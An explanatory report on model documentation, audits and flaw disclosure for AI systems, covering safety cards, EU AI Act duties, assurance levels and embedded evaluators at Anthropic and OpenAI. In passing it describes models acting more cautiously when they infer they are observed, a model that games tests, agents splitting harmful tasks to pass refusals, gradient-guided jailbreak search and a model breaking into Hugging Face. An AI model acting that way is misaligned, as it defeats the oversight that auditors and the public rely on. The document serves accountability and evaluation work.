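Real documents occasionally come close to this. Bhat and colleagues praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a program that finds people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warned that the program may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark surroundings. A shop that wants to count customers can check its cameras against these limits before buying anything. The shop would still need an error rate to estimate how many customers the program will miss.

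Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with similar detail about language models. Developers would record how the model responds when a user asks for something harmful directly, rephrases the request, presents it as role-play, builds up to it over several turns or tries a jailbreak. They would also give the size and date of the test, known failures and what they had not tested. Each card would cover a single release, and anyone who retrained the model would have to test it again, because even a little extra training can weaken its safeguards.

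Such a form takes time to complete, and some of the detail could help an attacker. If the developer of Example-4 published the exact prompts that made its model fail, people could copy them. The developer can usually publish how often the model fails and under what general conditions, and give the prompts only to customers who need them for testing. A toymaker, for example, can learn that long conversations are riskier without seeing the most effective jailbreak.

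### Formats for reporting test results

Two recent projects with similar names try to make test results easier to interpret. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) offers a short form for a model's developer to fill in. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. It has separate spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments, and "N.A." marks information the researchers could not find publicly.

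The researchers filled in the form for three existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba reported training on 119 languages, but the benchmarks it cited covered only 63. The researchers found no safety results for this model, although it is a base model, meant mainly for others to train further. When Google announced Gemini Flash 2.0, it mentioned a review by its safety committee but gave no concrete findings. For one version of OLMo 2, an open model, the developers reported a single safety average of 80.6 across six datasets, so a deployer can't tell whether the model did equally well on all six or very badly on one.

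Obvious gaps in a form make it harder to mistake a page of good scores for a complete assessment. But readers can't tell from an N.A. in the safety section whether the developer skipped the test, failed it or kept the result private. Dhar and colleagues also want each form to link to a procedure for disputing its claims, with deadlines for a reply. They acknowledge they have not yet shown that the form helps readers.

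*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results instead of relying on developers to fill in another form. By June 2026 it had covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of that benchmark. The software also shows whether the testers reported the settings needed to repeat the test, how well they documented the benchmark, who reported the result and whether it agrees with other results.

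Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. An engineer would see a list of missing settings, while an official would read that nobody had documented how the testers prompted the model.

For 96.5% of the publicly reported results, testers omitted at least one basic setting, such as the one that controls how random a model's answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For these, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers disclosed none.

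For 98.2% of all such pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely check a developer's score against anyone else's. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, which may explain some of those differences. Still, a buyer should hesitate to choose between two models based on scores that come from different testers and differ by only a few points.

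Both formats describe how models score on benchmarks, so neither would have given FoloToy the whole entry on matches. A deployer also needs to know about failures that no benchmark covers.

### Legal duties to inform deployers

The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These must state:

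- the intended purpose
- the accuracy found in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people
- the input data the system needs
- the measures for human oversight, and how to maintain the system.

This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, but it is legally binding. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, an employer that buys recruitment software can demand the same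 information in its contract, but a small firm may have little bargaining power.

Article 53 has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Their providers must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. It must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents:

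- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software and other technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

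A provider must convey the model's limitations, but Annex XII doesn't list error rates or test results among the required information, so the provider could argue that a general description is enough. The European Commission's code of practice includes a standard form that providers can use to meet the duty.

The Act in effect provides for a model's provider to inform the company that builds a recruitment tool, and for that company to inform the employer. For now only the first of these duties applies, so the toolmaker could learn of an error rate and not tell the employer. Article 53 also does not require providers to give information directly to an employer that only uses a finished chatbot.

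Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can often supply that information, so even a card with little detail may help a developer avoid the fuller duty.

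American hospitals have a more specific right to information about predictive tools, but they are about to lose it. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, who it is for, its known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. The US health department said certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals (Healthcare Finance News, *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*), so the requirement covered software used in the care of most of the country's patients.

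In December 2025, ONC, the health technology office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, proposed abolishing what it called the "AI model card" requirements. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removed only 14 criteria but still eliminated the model card requirements, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

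The repeal is final but not yet in force. According to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Once the repeal takes effect, a hospital that wants the information will have to negotiate for it.

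### Whether anyone reads them

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as one reason for the repeal, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a similar complaint about compulsory disclosure in 2011, arguing that documents such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, cost a lot to produce and can crowd out more useful information.

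Chae and colleagues reply that this criticism mostly concerns ordinary consumers, whereas the people who read model cards tend to have technical skills. That is a fair answer for an engineer choosing a model, but a weaker one for a doctor who has a few seconds to respond to a sepsis alert and won't open a list of 31 attributes. A hospital committee can study the document instead, once, before it buys the tool, and protect thousands of patients by rejecting a bad one or changing its settings.

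ONC's reason is also weaker than it sounds, because the duty had applied for less than a year when the office proposed the repeal. That is little time to demonstrate a benefit, and the lack of evidence would justify a study at least as well as a repeal.

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on whether model cards affect people's behavior. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. They were added in two batches, and the researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

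The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within the three weeks after both batches and should have affected the control group too. At best, the experiment shows that some people notice a card when they choose a model. It can't show whether they used the model more safely, and an informative card might reduce downloads by putting off people the model doesn't suit.

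Some deployers may read a warning and ignore it. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but companies still built medical products on it. They may have missed the advice or thought it was mainly there to protect OpenAI. If OpenAI had published a measured rate of invented text, it would have been harder to dismiss, and hospitals could have quoted it when they questioned the companies. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, and the possibility of a penalty gives them a reason to read those instructions.

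Writing a model card can also help a developer find flaws in time to fix them. A developer that must state an error rate for older men, for example, has to measure it first. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that shows the sections of a model card beside the code while a programmer is developing the model. In a study with 16 participants, those who had the tool thought more carefully about ethical concerns and the model's context. This was a small laboratory study, so it doesn't show that a company facing a launch deadline would do the same.

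Compulsory sections can also contain text that nobody has thought about. Liang and colleagues found that software had apparently generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. This is fine for a carbon estimate, which a program can calculate, but a generated paragraph about bias could lead readers to think somebody had tested for it. Buyers could guard against this by asking for the test results behind each claim.

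No one has yet shown that better documentation reduces harm. Chae and colleagues suggest following well-documented and poorly documented models for several years and comparing how often people misuse them. They concede that it would be hard to prove the documents caused any difference.

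## Audits of models and their developers

A hospital that reads a system card has to take the developer's word for almost everything in it, because the developer chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish. In an audit, someone else checks the developer's claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues split the auditor's work into two parts. Verification means finding out whether a particular claim is true. Evaluation against a standard means judging the company's systems and practices by a law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy.

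OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests. An auditor could verify this figure by rerunning the tests, reading a sample of the answers and checking that customers get the same model that OpenAI tested. To judge whether 91.5% is good enough, the auditor would also need a standard that sets a minimum, and developers have not agreed on one.

### Who checks, and what they check

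A developer that checks its own model does first-party work, as FoloToy did with its toys. In second-party work, the developer hires a contractor, such as a red team that reports only to the company. A third party is independent of the developer. These categories overlap in practice, because an independent group may still rely on the developer for access, office space or money. A second opinion can also come from the developer's own model, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

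An auditor can examine a model, a product built on it or the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the organisation, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the standing instructions after the audit, so the product no longer matches the one the auditor saw.
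- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help with it when an agent splits the job into many small steps.
- The company protects its public product well and its own computers badly. A thief who copies the model gets it without the filters.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model, shortly before release, come too late. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do the earlier testing itself, but the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 supports its argument, because an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind the breach.

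Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing time may point to a training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Their proposal covers only frontier developers, so it would not reach a deployer like the toy maker FoloToy. They reason that nobody can fully trust an audit of a product if the underlying model has never been audited. That is true, but a toy can still be badly designed even if its model was audited well.

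### What each kind of access reveals

Most outsiders can only send a model questions and read the answers, which auditors call black-box access. In the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than this.

PIRG exposed the teddy bear's flaws with queries alone, but queries reveal little about a flaw's cause. An auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter. The model may also respond differently to an auditor than to other people. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that models adapt their answers to who they infer is asking. Answers tended to be more cautious when a model inferred that the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small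 on average, but an auditor can't easily correct for them because newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user.

An auditor with the model's internal parameters (white-box access) can search much more efficiently. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, would get a harmful request past the model's refusals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are

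50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

possible strings, so trying them at random is hopeless. From the parameters, the auditor can calculate roughly how much each change of token would raise the chance of a harmful answer, try the most promising changes, and repeat. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further. If a dangerous ability that the developer said it had removed comes back after a short burst of training, the developer had only hidden it.

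Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and internal test results. An auditor could then check whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether the developer ran a test five times and published the best score. This access could lead to leaks, so they suggest that auditors could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, or through software that lets them run calculations on a model without copying it.

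Staff know things that aren't written down. An auditor who read only OpenAI's automated test results for the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have approved it, but could have learned of the expert testers' unease by talking to them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people, and that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

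### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and organisation | Some honest mistakes about that system |
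| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across the company | That the records are genuine, and that the ones not sampled resemble the rest | More mistakes, including some about the company as a whole, but probably not fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the company isn't running an unusually elaborate deception | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception |
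| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on systems, hardware and decisions | Very little | Any deception large enough to matter |

At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. If a developer has misreported five of 100 test results, an auditor who reruns 10 tests chosen at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the false results. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to rerun 45. If the developer chooses which tests to rerun, the auditor may find none of the false results, however many there are.

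AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues published their paper in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet possible because auditors lacked some of the technology, such as computing records that a company can't forge. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and early trials of the higher levels.

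Higher levels cost more, and a company with modest models may not need them. The more a company stands to gain from cutting corners, the stronger the case for a level that can detect deception. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment, and two work for a company that insures AI. They would benefit if auditing grew, so their estimates of what it can achieve may be somewhat optimistic.

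### When a finding expires

An audit that takes months can be out of date by the time it appears. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks, so a three-month audit that began on Astra's release day would have covered a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the assumptions behind it, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model rarely helps with cyberattacks as long as a named filter is on and the model has no access to outside networks. If the company switches the filter off for some customers, the finding should lapse for those customers immediately, without waiting for the auditor to write a new report.

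Auditors would need to check some parts of a company more often than others. How the company makes decisions changes slowly, so an occasional thorough review is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger an extra review. Software can continuously monitor for small changes, such as a looser filter. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to notice when an assumption behind a finding has failed, and the company will often know first. A company that hides a change can make an expired finding appear valid, unless the auditor has its own monitors.

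### What auditors leave out of their reports

Auditors also need to explain how they worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report on an evaluation should cover six things:

- who the auditors are, and their expertise and background
- what they examined and why, and what would make the result obsolete
- how they tested it, and how to interpret the scores
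- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how to request a correction.

Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues applied this standard to 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some written by developers and some by outside groups. They scored each item 0 (missing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (thorough). The reports did fairly well at describing what was examined (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15, the lowest average, on how the auditors were selected and paid.

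Only three reports scored above zero on selection and payment, and all three came from developers. The seven by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a zero doesn't mean that these groups had something to hide. But readers could not judge the groups' independence from the reports alone. Disclosure has since improved, and METR and Transluce now publish at least some of the terms on which they work.

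### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of mid-July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (acting on aims their developers did not intend). The eight-part argument mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

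*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

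Agreeing with the conclusion is therefore compatible with a low opinion of the method. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Imagine a method that reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and also 80% of the time when it is high. After such a method reports "low", the chance that the risk is high is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%.

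The reader has learned almost nothing. If the method reported "low" only 5% of the time when the risk was high, a "low" result would reduce the chance that the risk is high to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why METR's doubts matter even though it agreed with Anthropic. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and a method that reports "low" whatever the risk will give no warning when that happens.

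Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It bases this on four lines of evidence, each of which alone supports no more than "unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine more than one line of evidence, and Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations.

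The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the reasoning held together but could not check the facts, so the review was closer to peer review of a scientific paper than to an audit. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in October 2025, it had written answers and interviews as well as documents, but it still had to assume that the company was answering many questions in good faith. It acknowledged that a developer could have gamed the process.

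Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 review or redacted any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But when a company can veto reviews, the published ones are weaker evidence, because readers see only those the company allowed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under older terms. On 15 October 2026, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't block their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can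 require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that publishing some of the evidence about its safety would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read that evidence and tell the public their conclusions. This works only to the extent that the public trusts the evaluators.

METR's publications of 5 November 2026 tested that trust. METR had far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues, and it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this disagreement.

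METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that might speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't check without seeing it.

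OpenAI followed with a more restricted scheme. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, tests and the models that OpenAI's staff use, and will examine whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt.

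Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an audit's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, documents for safety cases and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

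OpenAI may also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. The second restriction is hard to justify after a model broke into Hugging Face in July. If Transluce found a dangerous flaw in a model like that one, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says it doesn't have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts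 Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule might well lead employees who are worried about a launch to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. His assessment seems fair. So far, Transluce's six-week arrangement resembles AAL-1 with a few features of AAL-2, while METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2.

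### Payment and independence

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

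An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several developers, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the study's design, including the option of a "silent exit" for participants. Such an option could make an industry look safer than it is, since the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to use it.

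Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to recuse themselves. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

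METR disclosed the social ties itself, which counts in its favour, as does its record. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an Anthropic report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR criticised the August report twice. A captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can dismiss its examiners.

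Working inside a company may also make auditors more lenient over time. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of technology law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo fears that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Yet he insists that auditors need access to people, so keeping them out of the building would not solve the problem. Replacing the team every year or two would help, but each new team would lack what the previous one had learned about the company.

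Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI's scheme already includes waiting periods and conflict disclosures. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways of paying for audits, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would add an organisation to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

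### Redactions

Chiodo considers any right to redact a fatal weakness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards is still wary and expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

METR's experience gives some support to both sides. Anthropic left an unflattering review untouched in October. In November it removed most of the key evidence from another assessment but left its conclusions unchanged. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a complete account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help rivals do the same. An evaluator can reduce the damage from such removals by publishing what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR did.

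Somebody outside the company should still read the full report. Transluce's full report will go to a board committee, which can question the executives but belongs to the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted reports to regulators in some cases. A regulator with technical staff could check whether the redacted passages contained trade secrets.

### Too few auditors, and no agreed standard

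Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that built the model, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Six people can't cover every role at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations, and that auditors earn accreditation in particular subjects. This would make better use of the existing experts, but they would still be scarce, and developers want to hire them too. While experts are scarce, auditing a few important claims thoroughly may be wiser than auditing everything superficially.

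The lack of standards makes weak audits hard to spot. Large AI companies signed an accord on independent assessment at the White House in September, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may do the assessing or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai describes a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, then tests them within narrow limits and issues a favourable report. Customers might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

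Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accredited assessors would bring it business. The rule could also shut out groups such as METR if accreditation rewarded experience with paperwork more than skill in testing models. The complaint is still sound, and groups with no fees at stake are working on the problem. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators. Readers will be able to see how the audit was done, but the standard doesn't define how safe a model has to be.

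### Audits that protect the company

A bad audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. New York City's law on audits of hiring software, for instance, seems to have been too narrow to change much.

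Any scheme should at least avoid these three failures, but the arrangements of late 2026 do so only in part. Evaluators working inside the companies can examine causes of risk, such as training and weak monitoring, that tests of a finished product would miss. They do less about everyday harms. METR's reviews of Anthropic deal with catastrophes, and the published plans of Apollo and Transluce concern deception and loss of control. A clinic could not learn from any of this work how often its transcription software invents a symptom. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also cover errors that hurt users and harms such as addiction to AI.

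One of the main arguments for audits, made by Brundage and colleagues, is that a company can use an audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. This is fair when the audit examined whatever later went wrong. But a company could also commission a narrow audit, pass it, and then cite it in a lawsuit over a harm that the auditor never looked at. Courts and regulators could prevent this by giving an audit weight only for the systems, versions and risks it covered, and only while its assumptions hold. They would need to know those limits, which is a practical reason to insist on the details that Staufer and colleagues found missing from most reports.

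## Reports of flaws from outside the company

Unlike auditors, most people who come across a flaw in a model have no agreement with the company. They are users, academics, journalists or consumer groups, like the PIRG testers who bought a talking bear. They have to decide whom to tell, how much to say, and when to tell everyone else. People in software security have spent about 30 years working out answers to these questions, and those who want better reporting for AI mostly start from those answers.

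### How disclosure works in software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed time. It usually has four steps.

1. *Report.* A researcher writes privately to the company or project that maintains the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects many companies, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
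2. *Confirm.* The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that nobody on the team gives a verdict before one of them has read the report and tried it out. PHP is a programming language behind much of the web, but its security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors.
3. *Fix.* The maintainers write and test a patch. They may share it early with companies that distribute the software, under an embargo, which is a promise to keep quiet until a set date.
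4. *Publish.* The maintainers release the patch and a description of the flaw together. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and usually a severity score, so that anyone who runs the software can look up whether they need to act.

If the maintainers do nothing, the researcher can publish the flaw after an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for as long as nobody else noticed it.

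Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it has worked for at least one language model. In 2023, researchers mostly from Google found that ChatGPT would sometimes output pieces of its training data if a user asked it to repeat a word forever. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, as Cattell and colleagues recount. But this was a specific attack on one company's product, and many model flaws are less clear-cut.

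### Why model flaws fit badly

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot confuses two medicines with similar names. She asks for the dose of one of them in 50 separate conversations, and 14 times she gets the dose of the other. She tries a second company's chatbot and gets the wrong dose 6 times out of 50.

Her first difficulty is that these chatbots are right most of the time, whereas a software vulnerability usually either lets an attacker in or doesn't. The developer could reply that every model makes mistakes, or that she happened to pick an unusually confusing pair of names.

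The developer may also be unable to fix the flaw completely, since retraining, filters and warnings might each only reduce the errors. If the pharmacist repeats her 50 conversations after the fix and sees no errors, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 6%. She may not know which version she is testing, because developers can change a hosted model without telling its users.

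A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model may need to report it to other companies too. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text developed on open models could also get ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to answer requests they would normally refuse. Models trained in similar ways on similar text can easily share a weakness, whereas a bug in one company's code seldom appears in a competitor's unless they share that code.

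Finally, people may disagree about whether she has found a flaw at all. If the product's documentation warns against medical use, the developer can argue that she misused the product.

The CVE catalogue helped little with any of this. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two entries that concerned machine learning. One was for a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint, which revealed enough about its scores for outsiders to build a copy and practise evading it. The other was for a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building products on language models, that let an attacker run code through the model. Both were security problems. A model giving a wrong dose would not qualify, because the catalogue covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

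### A process for flaws that are not security holes

Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the four steps but measuring each report against an extended model card, which the developer publishes first. The card states the model's intent (what it is for, with measurable targets where possible) and scope (known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year). For example, a maker of malware detectors might promise to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand.

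A reporter then submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they violate the card. The developer checks that the samples show what the reporter claims, and decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the intent. It can reject the report, including on statistical grounds, or request more data. The reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. If the developer has confidential data showing that the samples are unrepresentative, the panel can examine it in private. Once the developer accepts a report, software reruns the samples on later versions to check whether the flaw has come back.

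A developer could try to avoid all this by promising almost nothing in the model's card. Cattell and colleagues note that the French company Mistral published a sparse card for one of its models because the model was meant for others to build products on. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause. If more than a set share of users rely on a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope even if the developer didn't intend it. The pharmacist could then argue that a line in the card against medical use shouldn't settle the matter, because so many people ask chatbots about medicines. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold and find out how people use the model, and the developer holds most of the information about use.

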